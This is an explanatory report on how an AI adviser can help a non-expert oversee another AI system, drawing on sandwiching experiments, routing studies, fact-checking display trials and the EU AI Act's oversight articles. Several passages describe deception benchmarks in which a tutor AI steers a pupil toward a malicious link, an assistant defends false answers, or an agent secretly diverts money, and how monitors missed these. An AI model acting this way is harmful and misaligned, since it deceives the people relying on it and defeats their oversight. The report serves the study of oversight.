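# How an AI adviser can help a non-expert supervise another AI system

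## The overseer, the adviser and the overseen system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of an AI system by a person who has the authority to change what the system does or undo its effects. Laws and company rules rely heavily on it, but people hand work to AI systems partly because they lack the time or training to do it themselves, and someone who lacks the training often can't judge well whether the work was done correctly. One remedy is to give that person a second AI system as an adviser. AI safety researchers treat this as part of *scalable oversight*, which covers supervision methods that should keep working once AI systems surpass their supervisors.

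The arrangement has three parties. The *overseer* is the person who must judge the AI system's work and can reject, correct or stop it. In this report, the overseer has no expertise in that work. The *overseen system* is the AI system whose answers or actions the overseer judges. The *adviser* is the AI system that helps the overseer judge them.

In an invented example, the office manager of a small clinic runs the front desk, the staff rota and the supply cupboard but has never studied accounting. A bookkeeping agent (an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself) reads incoming invoices, compares them with the clinic's orders and proposes payments. No payment goes out until the office manager releases it. Next to each proposed payment, she sees comments from an AI adviser, which runs on a different underlying model in the hope that the two systems will not make the same mistakes.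 She can release the payment, hold it, send it back with a correction or switch the agent off. An outside accountant checks the books once a year.

### What the overseer is there to do

The office manager has to notice that something about a payment may be wrong, judge whether it is, and intervene if so. These tasks make up the *oversight function*, which is to form a judgment that can differ from the AI systems' and to have the power to change what happens. European law divides the task similarly. The AI Act's provision on human oversight, reproduced as it stood in July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to monitor its operation and detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override that output or stop the system. A clinic's bookkeeping agent may well fall outside the high-risk class,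 but overseeing it involves the same tasks.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and set out four conditions the overseer must meet. The first is *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference, which a mere observer or someone with a broken stop button lacks. The second is *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. This knowledge need not be perfect. The third is *self-control*, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. It includes staying attentive, so a job dull enough to make any normal person's mind wander undermines it. The fourth is *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of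 AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to interface design and adds that satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely.

An adviser mainly affects what the office manager can know about the system (her epistemic access). It cannot give her the power to change what the system does (causal power), which depends on how the clinic has set up its bank account. She may also pay less attention if the adviser's comments are nearly always right.

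Suppose she releases whatever the adviser approves and holds whatever it flags. From outside this looks like human approval. Yet every faulty payment that the adviser misses goes out, and every sound payment that it wrongly flags stays behind, exactly as they would if the clinic had connected the adviser straight to the bank. For a yes-or-no decision, simple bookkeeping gives what she would have to contribute:

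*gain over the adviser alone = share of cases in which she rightly overrules it − share of cases in which she wrongly overrules it*

If she never overrules the adviser, both terms are zero and so is her contribution. Overruling it at random is worse if the adviser is right more than half the time, because the second term then exceeds the first. To contribute, she needs reasons for disagreeing that depend on whether the adviser is actually wrong. Her signature doesn't give the clinic someone to blame for the faults that the adviser misses, either. Sterz and colleagues tie moral responsibility to the same conditions as effective oversight, including epistemic access, and she has no such access to those faults.

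### Reliance and bias

*Over-reliance* is following the adviser when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. Suppose the adviser approves a second invoice for repairing the steriliser. The office manager remembers that the engineer came only once, but she assumes the software found another visit and pays. *Under-reliance* is failing to use the adviser's help when it is right. For example, the adviser points out that the bank details on a supplier's invoice have changed, but the office manager pays anyway because she has dealt with the supplier for ten years.

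Both terms describe how a decision turns out, while other terms name habits of mind that can lead to such outcomes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. For example, the agent marks a delivery of gloves as complete, and the overseer still believes it despite the signed delivery note in her tray, which records eight boxes out of ten. *Confirmation bias*, which can occur without a machine, is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Convinced that the cleaning firm is honest, she opens its contract to check a bill, sees that the hourly rate matches, and closes it without comparing the hours. *Anchoring* is the influence of the first figure or opinion a person meets on their later estimates. The adviser puts the expected electricity bill at about 2,400 euros, and she settles on 2,300 as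 reasonable, though an hour earlier, before seeing any figure, she would have said 1,600.

These habits can reinforce one another. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that an evaluator may start out believing that the system is extremely competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying for an evaluation. Confirmation bias then protects this trust in the machine. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations bring in many of these systems to improve on human experts, then appoint the same experts to catch the systems' errors. The clinic has appointed a non-expert instead.

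### Sandwiching

Testing whether an adviser improves an overseer's judgment requires someone who knows which judgments were correct. Such a person is hard to find once an AI system outdoes every available human at a task. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way to study the problem before that point, which she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. They then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments without using the experts' knowledge. The experts grade the result at the end. At the clinic, the bookkeeping agent would be sandwiched between the office manager, who is less capable at the task, and the accountant, who is more capable.

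Cotra's examples included people who cannot program supervising a model that writes short functions, and people fluent in only one of two languages supervising translation between the two. She expected the aids that mattered to include models trained to explain technical terms, or to find and summarise relevant papers for the human judges, which is an early description of the adviser.

One commenter under the post doubted that the problem would be solved. A business owner who hires a lawyer to draw up a contract knows little law, and the lawyer knows little about what the business wants. The commenter argued that people have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution, and that an owner who also knew the law would usually get a much better contract. Cotra herself was unsure what happens when no human expert is left to do the grading. She started by assuming that methods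 had a good chance of still working on models slightly better than the best humans if they had already worked across several domains and levels of human skill, with no expert knowledge leaking in.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to documents that specify what a piece of software should do. A non-expert user has an intention but limited means of stating or checking it. A model writes the document, and an expert who takes no part in the writing serves as the evaluator.

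### The 2022 experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first trial of sandwiching, run mostly at the AI company Anthropic. Participants answered two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of them specialised. QuALITY tests the understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading the whole story. Participants could question a chat model with 52 billion parameters however they liked, and could reset the conversation when they suspected the model had said something false.

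The team hired ten people, five for each task, but excluded one from each group who scored too high unaided to count as a non-expert (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories). The other eight each answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it, so any benefit from practice would have favoured the unaided score.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
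|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, a result known as *complementarity*. Participants described methods in their notes that may explain this. They asked for single facts and definitions before asking the whole question, which one participant credited with preventing "believing false answers". They also gave the model each option as a separate true-or-false question, reset it between questions, and checked its answers for contradictions. For questions about the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

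Bowman and colleagues did not claim to have found an adequate method of oversight, and several features of the experiment support their caution. It used answer keys in place of experts. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked, an opportunity that real overseers usually lack. Dropping the two strongest participants was hard to avoid, but it made the study less likely to include people the model fails to help. The same model was also both the adviser and the overseen system, so the experiment had no equivalent of the independent adviser in the clinic.

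Participants also became overconfident with the model's help. Their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, overtaking their accuracy. The group's weighted vote had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims that they had little means of checking.

### The reanalysis

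Recchia and colleagues obtained the data and found that longer conversations with the model went with worse answers on the exam questions. One might expect the opposite if cross-examining the model produced the gain. Participants sent 4.52 messages on average when they ended up right and 5.60 when they ended up wrong. The gap was wider in data from a replication, at 3.61 against 5.80. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also right less often. On the stories, the length of the conversation made no detectable difference.

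This does not by itself show that questioning the model did harm, because people talk longer about questions they find hard and also get those questions wrong more often. But Recchia and colleagues point out that a simpler strategy would produce the same pattern. People could answer when they know the answer and otherwise defer to the model. They would then score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone scrutinising what the model said.

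A rough calculation, which neither paper makes, gives an idea of how far that strategy could go. Let *k* be the share of questions to which a participant knows the answer. If the participant guesses among four options on the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so an unaided score of 57.2% implies a *k* of about 43%. If the participant instead copies the model on the rest, and the model is right 57.2% of the time there too, the expected score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or roughly 75.6%, which is close to the participants' actual score of 75.4%.

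This estimate is probably a little high, because questions that stump people are probably harder for the model too. If so, plain deference would have scored lower, and questioning the model must have made up the difference. Still, plain deference comes close enough to the actual exam result that the result cannot count as evidence of scrutiny. For the stories, the same calculation gives about 72%, and participants reached 76.8%. With four people the difference may be noise, but a real difference would make sense, because anyone can look for a quotation in a text without already knowing the answer. Recchia and colleagues also allow that the reading task may have drawn on other skills.

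It matters which strategy people used because "answer if I know, otherwise defer" helps less as models improve. Suppose the person can answer a share *k* of the questions, and the model has accuracy *m* and errs as often on those questions as on the others. The strategy then beats the model alone by *k*(1 − *m*). With *k* at 43%, that is about 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57% of the time, 4 points at 90%, and less than 1 point at 98%. *k* also shrinks as tasks get harder. A growing share of the remaining errors are ones the overseer cannot recognise, and an overseer who defers to the model accepts all of those. Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage to fade for this reason as models' factual knowledge becomes more complete. Their two experiments, on questions about which participants knew little, found no overall benefit from the forms of help they tested.

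For the office manager, the strategy loses its value faster on some questions than on others. She can add little to the model's judgment about whether the clinic should book a leased scanner as an expense, and she will probably add less with each new model. She has an advantage in judging whether the engineer came once or twice, because she was in the building. A model can't learn that from textbooks, but connecting the clinic's bookkeeping agent to the visitors' log would remove even this advantage.

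## Dividing the work between overseer and adviser

The office manager knows more than the software about some parts of a payment and less about others, so the clinic has to decide which payments, and which parts of them, she should judge. It could ask her to judge every payment, or it could settle most payments by the adviser's *verdict* (its conclusion on the case, such as "safe to approve") and send her the rest. Researchers call the second approach *routing*. It usually sends a case to the person when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold.

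### The routing rule

Routing changes nothing in the cases that stay with the AI. Its effect on accuracy depends entirely on the cases that go to the person:

*gain over AI alone = share of cases sent to the person × (person's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)*

Suppose the clinic makes 1,000 payments a year and the office manager judges 50 of them. If she judges 70% of the 50 correctly and the adviser would have judged 60% correctly, she gets five more decisions right a year than the adviser would have. This raises overall accuracy by 0.05 × 0.10, or half a percentage point. How well she would have judged the other 950 doesn't affect this gain.

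As with overruling the adviser, the overseer's contribution depends on how often she is right where the AI is wrong, minus how often the reverse happens. If both make mistakes on the same payments, she can't improve the results, however the clinic divides the work. This can easily happen when both rely on the same invoice and neither has reason to doubt it.

The clinic has to pick out the payments where she would do better before anyone knows the right answer, so it isn't enough for her errors to differ from the adviser's. If the adviser's confidence were unrelated to its errors, the 50 payments would in effect be a random sample, and the term in brackets would be the overall difference in accuracy, which is negative whenever the adviser is more accurate overall. So the adviser needs to be less confident where it is wrong. Even then, routing can fail, because the payments that are hard for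 the adviser may be hard for her too.

### Routing on nine sets of questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some sources test expert knowledge or reasoning, some require looking up facts, and one is the harder part of QuALITY, the story-reading test from the 2022 experiment. In the other three, the task is to judge from conversations and work logs whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, a tutor tries to get its pupil to do something unsafe, such as clicking a dubious link. In Web of Lies, an assistant may defend false answers. In SHADE-Arena, an agent may carry out a harmful secret task alongside its official one.

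GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and its most frequent answer counted as its final one. The team also collected answers from 420 lay raters on an online platform, with three to five raters per question. The raters could search the web and use AI tools but were told not to rely on AI alone. The team dropped one source of questions because the model already scored 98.3% on it. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to set the routing thresholds and the other 952 to test them.

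On the test questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of the people 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points over the model alone is about four questions out of 952, and the team estimated afterwards that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result is compatible with no gain. The best rules also used the people's own confidence, which takes a lot of effort in practice because people have to work through a case before they can report how sure they are. The simplest rule, which uses only the model's confidence, reached 69.2%.

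The gain was small partly because people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect router would have sent people exactly those questions and raised accuracy to about 78%. Sending them a random tenth of the questions would have lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, a tenth of the 19-point gap between people and model. The actual rules left between 93% and 99% of questions with the model and achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

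The model's confidence was also a poor guide to those questions. The team compared several confidence scores. On a mixed set of 191 questions, the best one rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. On the three deception sets, every score did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Rescaling the scores can improve calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right, but it can't make wrong answers stand out from right ones, which is what a router needs.

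Where the model's confidence did pick out hard questions, people found them hard too. For each source, the team set aside the questions the model was least confident about, 122 of them in the test portion. The model's accuracy on these fell to 37.7%, and individual raters' accuracy fell from 43.5% on the whole test to 28.4%.

Cases could also be routed by type. Xu and colleagues read through the disagreements and found some patterns. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model detected technical threats, such as disguised links. In SHADE-Arena, people recognised frauds familiar from everyday life, while the model detected sabotage that could be found only by comparing each action with its instructions, such as a wrong allocation of money. The team identified these patterns after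 seeing the answers, and some are based on a handful of questions, so they still need testing on new cases. If they hold, the clinic could send the office manager every first payment to a new supplier and every bill for work done on the premises, whatever the adviser's confidence, and leave the arithmetic and tax rates to the software.

### Showing people two candidate answers

The team tried two forms of help on the low-confidence questions. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

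If all 122 questions go to unaided individuals, the difference in brackets in the routing rule is 28.4 − 37.7, or −9.3 points. If those individuals are given the two candidate answers, it is +0.6 points, which is less than one question in 122. These questions make up about 13% of the whole test, so sending them all to unaided people would lower the overall score by about 1.2 points, and sending them to people with the candidate answers would raise it by less than 0.1.

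The model was right on 46 of these questions and wrong on 76. With the published accuracies for each group, one can work out how the people's answers differed from the model's:

| Share of answers to the 122 questions | Unaided | Shown two candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, model wrong | 12.0% | 15.3% |
| Person wrong, model right | 21.3% | 14.7% |
| Person's accuracy minus model's | −9.3 points | +0.6 points |

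About two thirds of the improvement came from participants contradicting the model less often when it was right, which they could have achieved by copying it. The increase in the first row is small enough to be due to chance. When the model was wrong, participants still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

Making people more accurate on average also doesn't guarantee better results when questions are divided between them and the model. Xu and colleagues calculated the score that perfect routing between person and model would have reached on these questions. When people's answers were combined by majority vote, that score was 53.3% with unaided people and 51.6% with people who had seen the candidate answers. With individual responses, it rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. Seeing the candidate answers made people more accurate but didn't clearly make their errors more different from the model's.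 An earlier Google DeepMind study of fact-checking had more success with a different form of help.

### Splitting a case into parts

In the second form of help, the model broke each question into smaller tasks, nearly nine on average, answered each one and gave its confidence in the answer. Tasks with a confidence below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, went to a person. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

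This worked when the parts were independent. A question that requires finding one fact, then using it to find a second, divides naturally into searches. On low-confidence questions of that kind, accuracy was 55% with the work divided, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the model. On the long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but almost no tasks went to people, and the model's own score was also 62.5%. Dividing the questions seems to have helped the model find the relevant passages. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%, or one question in twelve. Most of these required combining several pieces of expert knowledge, and sometimes the model answered every part confidently but wrongly, so nothing reached a person.

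The method answered all 17 questions about deception wrongly. In one, a tutor giving a gardening lesson was quietly trying to get a pupil to click a malicious link, and the model divided the conversation into ten tasks about gardening. In another, an agent was secretly moving money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 tasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all with high confidence and sent none to a person. None of the tasks was to check whether the agent was behaving suspiciously, so neither the model nor a person answered that question.

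We can't conclude from seventeen questions and one method of division that splitting always fails here. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to include the question of suspicious behaviour among the parts, or keeping the conversation whole and highlighting passages, but they haven't tested either. At the clinic, an adviser could make the same mistake by dividing a payment into the invoice number, total, tax rate and due date, and finding all four correct on a bill for work that nobody did. Whatever parts the office manager receives, she also needs the undivided question of whether the clinic should pay the bill at all.

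### What earlier experiments found

The GPT-5-mini results are consistent with earlier research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

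The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the collection found both results using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. This hypothesis would explain why an untrained overseer is in a particularly weak position, since she lacks the skill she needs to know when to override the AI.

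In more than 95% of the systems in these experiments, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to person and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the uncertainty ranged from a clear loss to a large gain. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). Studies with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons. *AutoAnalysis* calls this finding exploratory, because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways too. The researchers also checked only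 small samples of the agents' work by hand.

The experiments give the clinic a reason to be careful about having the office manager make every final decision. If she is worse than the adviser at recording a leased scanner in the accounts, giving her the final say on it will probably make the books worse. There is less evidence on what to do instead, because so few of the experiments tested alternatives.

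### What European law requires

Legal requirements, as well as accuracy, are a reason to divide the work. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene in the AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's text of Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Besides giving overseers the abilities listed earlier, the provider must enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must be able to override the output "in any particular situation".

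On a plain reading, this requires the provider to make every output open to challenge, but it doesn't require a person to review each one. Routing could therefore satisfy it, as long as the overseer can also access the cases that stay with the AI. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, unless the system is used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum and EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

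Article 26 applies to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

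The article doesn't define how much competence an overseer needs, or whether an AI adviser can make up for what a non-expert lacks. An adviser might count as support, but the article lists support in addition to competence, so it would be risky for a bank to appoint someone who understands nothing about lending and rely on the adviser. It is also unsettled how anyone would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. The routing rule should be tested by experiment, because a checklist would pass an overseer who approves everything.

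The duties cover uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including certain applications in education, hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Neither set of duties applies yet. The Annex III rules were due on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force a few days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for the products. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards that would help companies comply. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether certain AI systems count as high-risk. The definition now excludes systems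 intended only for purposes such as automation or convenience.

### Whether a less accurate person should stay

Where the law doesn't require an overseer, the clinic still has to decide whether the office manager should oversee decisions on which she is less accurate than the AI. One argument for keeping her is that some decisions have no correct answer. The clinic might want to pay a struggling local supplier early, or stop using a firm that treats its staff badly. An accountant can't mark such a choice right or wrong, and the AI's accuracy on past invoices doesn't show that it would choose what the clinic wants. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count judgments about justice and fairness among the tasks of oversight, and Xu and colleagues add that such judgments need people most in situations unlike those the AI has encountered before. This argument supports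 leaving decisions about what the clinic wants to the office manager, but not questions with a correct answer, such as the tax rate.

A person may also notice a fault that two AI systems both overlook, even systems from different companies, because the person's knowledge comes from elsewhere. In the experiment with GPT-5-mini, the people's majority vote was right on roughly three in ten of the questions that the model got wrong. But there were many more questions on which the people were wrong and the model was right, and nobody could tell in advance which were which.

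The argument from distrust is harder to test. A high score on past cases is good evidence about a system that makes unintentional mistakes, but much weaker evidence about one that might behave well under examination and differently later, or that an outsider has manipulated. Keeping a person as overseer means that no AI makes the final decision, but the person also has to be able to recognise deception, and the evidence that people can do this is mixed. On Hidden Agenda, the people's majority vote scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%, a difference of one question in 60. On SHADE-Arena, people scored 42.2% on a yes-or-no question and the model scored 57.8%. About two thirds of the logs in that set were deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would probably have beaten both.

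The experiments are evidence against keeping the office manager as overseer, because a person less accurate than the AI usually made its result worse. Gaube and colleagues also warn that oversight can introduce its own errors and biases. They consider the worst case to be an illusion of control, where a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it. For example, the clinic's owners might cancel the accountant's yearly check because the office manager approves every payment. The clinic would then be less safe than if it had no overseer and the owners knew that.

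Part of the disagreement is about what the overseer is supposed to achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. The person can take over when the system fails, detect errors and decide whether to override them, or work with the AI well enough that together they outperform either alone. The experiments on combined performance measure the third. An office manager who can't improve on the adviser's average performance may still be able to pay the staff by hand when the payroll software fails.

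The other part is about the cost of mistakes, which the routing rule ignores because it counts all errors equally. Suppose she holds ten sound payments by mistake, at a cost of 15 euros each in phone calls and late fees, and stops one fraudulent payment of 4,000 euros that the adviser had approved. She has lowered the number of correct decisions by nine and saved the clinic 3,850 euros. At these prices, holding a payment is worthwhile if about one hold in 270 turns out to be right. Replacing accuracy with average cost gives a version of the rule that takes this into account:

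*saving over AI alone = share of cases sent to the person × (AI's average cost of errors on those cases − person's average cost of errors on those cases)*

If the overseer can only hold payments, her mistakes cause delays. If she can also release payments that the adviser has flagged, a single mistake can cost as much as the fraud she might have stopped, so the clinic would do better to have the accountant confirm those releases. This division doesn't suit every kind of work. Wrongly stopping a loan application harms the applicant, and wrongly delaying a diagnosis can be as dangerous as getting it wrong. In those settings, an overseer who is often mistaken needs much better evidence before she intervenes, and the adviser has to help her get it.

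## Choosing what the adviser shows

To reach a verdict on a payment, an adviser searches files, picks out passages and reasons about what it found. The clinic can show the office manager all of this or only part. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about an AI fact-checker built at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) pointed out that the same research can be presented in ways that are more or less helpful and more or less leading. A leading display pushes the person towards the adviser's conclusion, which helps if the conclusion is right and does harm if it is wrong.

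### From search results to a verdict

The table lists six things an adviser can show, roughly from least to most leading. The examples are about the second invoice for repairing the steriliser, which puzzles the office manager because she remembers only one visit.

| What the adviser shows | What she can verify | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Search results: every file that mentions the repair firm | What each file contains, if she opens it | That the search covered the right files |
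| Quoted evidence: the lines with the date and the work done | That the invoice contains those words, and what they mean | That no other line changes the picture |
| The place to look: the visitors' log for the day of the visit | What the log contains | That a fault would show up there |
| Reasoning: why a second visit is plausible | Steps that depend on documents or on things she knows | Steps that depend on expertise she lacks |
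| Verdict: "safe to approve" | Nothing, unless she judges the payment herself | The whole conclusion |
| Confidence: "94%" | Nothing about this payment, only the adviser's record over many | That the record applies to this case |

The order is only rough. The adviser chooses the quotations, and an accurate quotation can mislead if the next line of the contract cancels it. Pointing to the visitors' log also hints that something is wrong with the visit. But search results, quotations and a place to look all give the office manager something to examine that exists independently of the adviser. If she gets only a verdict, she has to either accept it or judge the payment from scratch.

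A non-expert can check some of the adviser's reasoning but has to take the rest on trust. She can check "The invoice charges for two hours and the worksheet shows one" against the two documents. But if the adviser says "A follow-up visit is normal after this kind of repair", she has to take its word about sterilisers. A confidence figure gives her even less to examine, and how people interpret such figures is a separate question.

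### The fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested these displays on people checking facts. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

The adviser was a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it came from the same family as the system it was checking. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded the runs that failed a format check, and took the most common verdict among the rest. The adviser's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, and could range from 0.5 to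 1.

The overseers came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. The team selected them for general competence, not for skill at checking facts. In the first wave, 475 people worked without help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of the sentences. The adviser alone was right on 87.7%.

The team then routed the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the adviser's confidence was 0.62 or lower to the majority vote, and let the adviser decide the rest. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the adviser 60.5%. The gain from routing is therefore 280/1,918 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points, which accounts for the rise from the adviser's 87.7% to the combined score of 89.3%.

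Routing had gained only 0.4 points in the GPT-5-mini experiment. It did better here because the adviser's confidence predicted its accuracy fairly well, and because people's accuracy fell less than the adviser's on the sentences the adviser was unsure about. The team picked the threshold on the same sentences it used to measure the result, which probably inflates the result slightly. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the adviser alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular threshold.

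### Ten groups and nine displays

In the second wave, the team divided participants into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the other nine saw a different selection from the adviser's output, with a warning that it could mislead.

In a sample display for a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, the evidence consisted of quotations from named websites, including one stating that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and another that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. The full display added a summary of what the evidence implied for each claim, a verdict of "accurate" and a confidence of 95%. Someone who saw only the quotations could reach the same verdict by comparing the two numbers.

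The table gives individual accuracy for three of the ten groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences. "Evidence" here includes the search results, which always accompanied it.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Adviser's verdict right | Adviser's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

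The 45% is calculated from the other figures. The adviser was right on 60.5% of these sentences. If people were right on 86% of the sentences the adviser got right, and on 69.8% overall, they must have been right on about 45% of the rest.

Showing the adviser's reasoning and verdict together helped people most when the adviser was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Adding a confidence figure changed little. People were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right, and they still did clearly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence figure but no reasoning also did harm when the adviser was wrong. People who saw only a verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, also scored lower than unaided people in those cases, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

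Seven of the nine displays helped people when the adviser was right, but with all of those except evidence, people scored lower than the unaided group when the adviser was wrong. Search results alone made no clear difference (68.7% overall), and neither did a pair of write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts (64.9%). All nine displays slowed people down. Search results slowed them the most, and evidence slowed them more than some of the others.

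The harm from a reasoned verdict is better established than the overall benefit of evidence. The harm was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit had a *p*-value of 0.023, so a difference at least this large would arise about 2.3% of the time if evidence had no effect. But the team compared nine displays with the unaided group, so the chance that at least one of them would look this different by luck is higher, very roughly one in six.

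### What happened with practice

The second wave produced too few judgments per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the team repeated the evidence display with 264 people, this time allowing people from the earlier experiments to take part. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the adviser's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, the study's best result.

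Evidence may not account for all of the two-point difference between 89.3% and 91.3%. The unaided votes came from the first wave, and many of the people who saw the evidence may have had practice by the time they saw it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could have contributed to the high score.

A third wave allows a fairer comparison because aided and unaided groups worked at the same time. The participants came from the same pool and were more experienced by then, partly through other teams' fact-checking tasks. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Showing people evidence no longer gave a detectable benefit. With routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% using the majority vote of unaided people and 90.5% using the majority vote of people who saw evidence.

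The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% without help to 70.0%. People had become better at the task, so following an adviser that was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences could reduce their accuracy more. At the clinic, a display that helps the office manager in her first month may make her less accurate after a year.

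### How far the results carry

The study tested one adviser on one task, and that adviser had a safeguard that many others lack. Its format check rejected any run in which a quotation did not match the retrieved text word for word. People could therefore trust that the quotations were real, although the source might still be unreliable or irrelevant. Showing evidence may be no safer than showing a verdict if an adviser invents quotations or paraphrases them loosely.

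The measure of over-reliance is also coarse. The team divided the sentences by whether the adviser's final verdict was right, and didn't check whether each quotation or step of reasoning was right. An adviser can find good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. This may be why people who saw only the evidence did no worse on the sentences that the adviser got wrong. The result doesn't show how they would have done with bad evidence.

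The scoring also counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, but an overseer who can hold a payment and ask the accountant is often right to say she can't tell.

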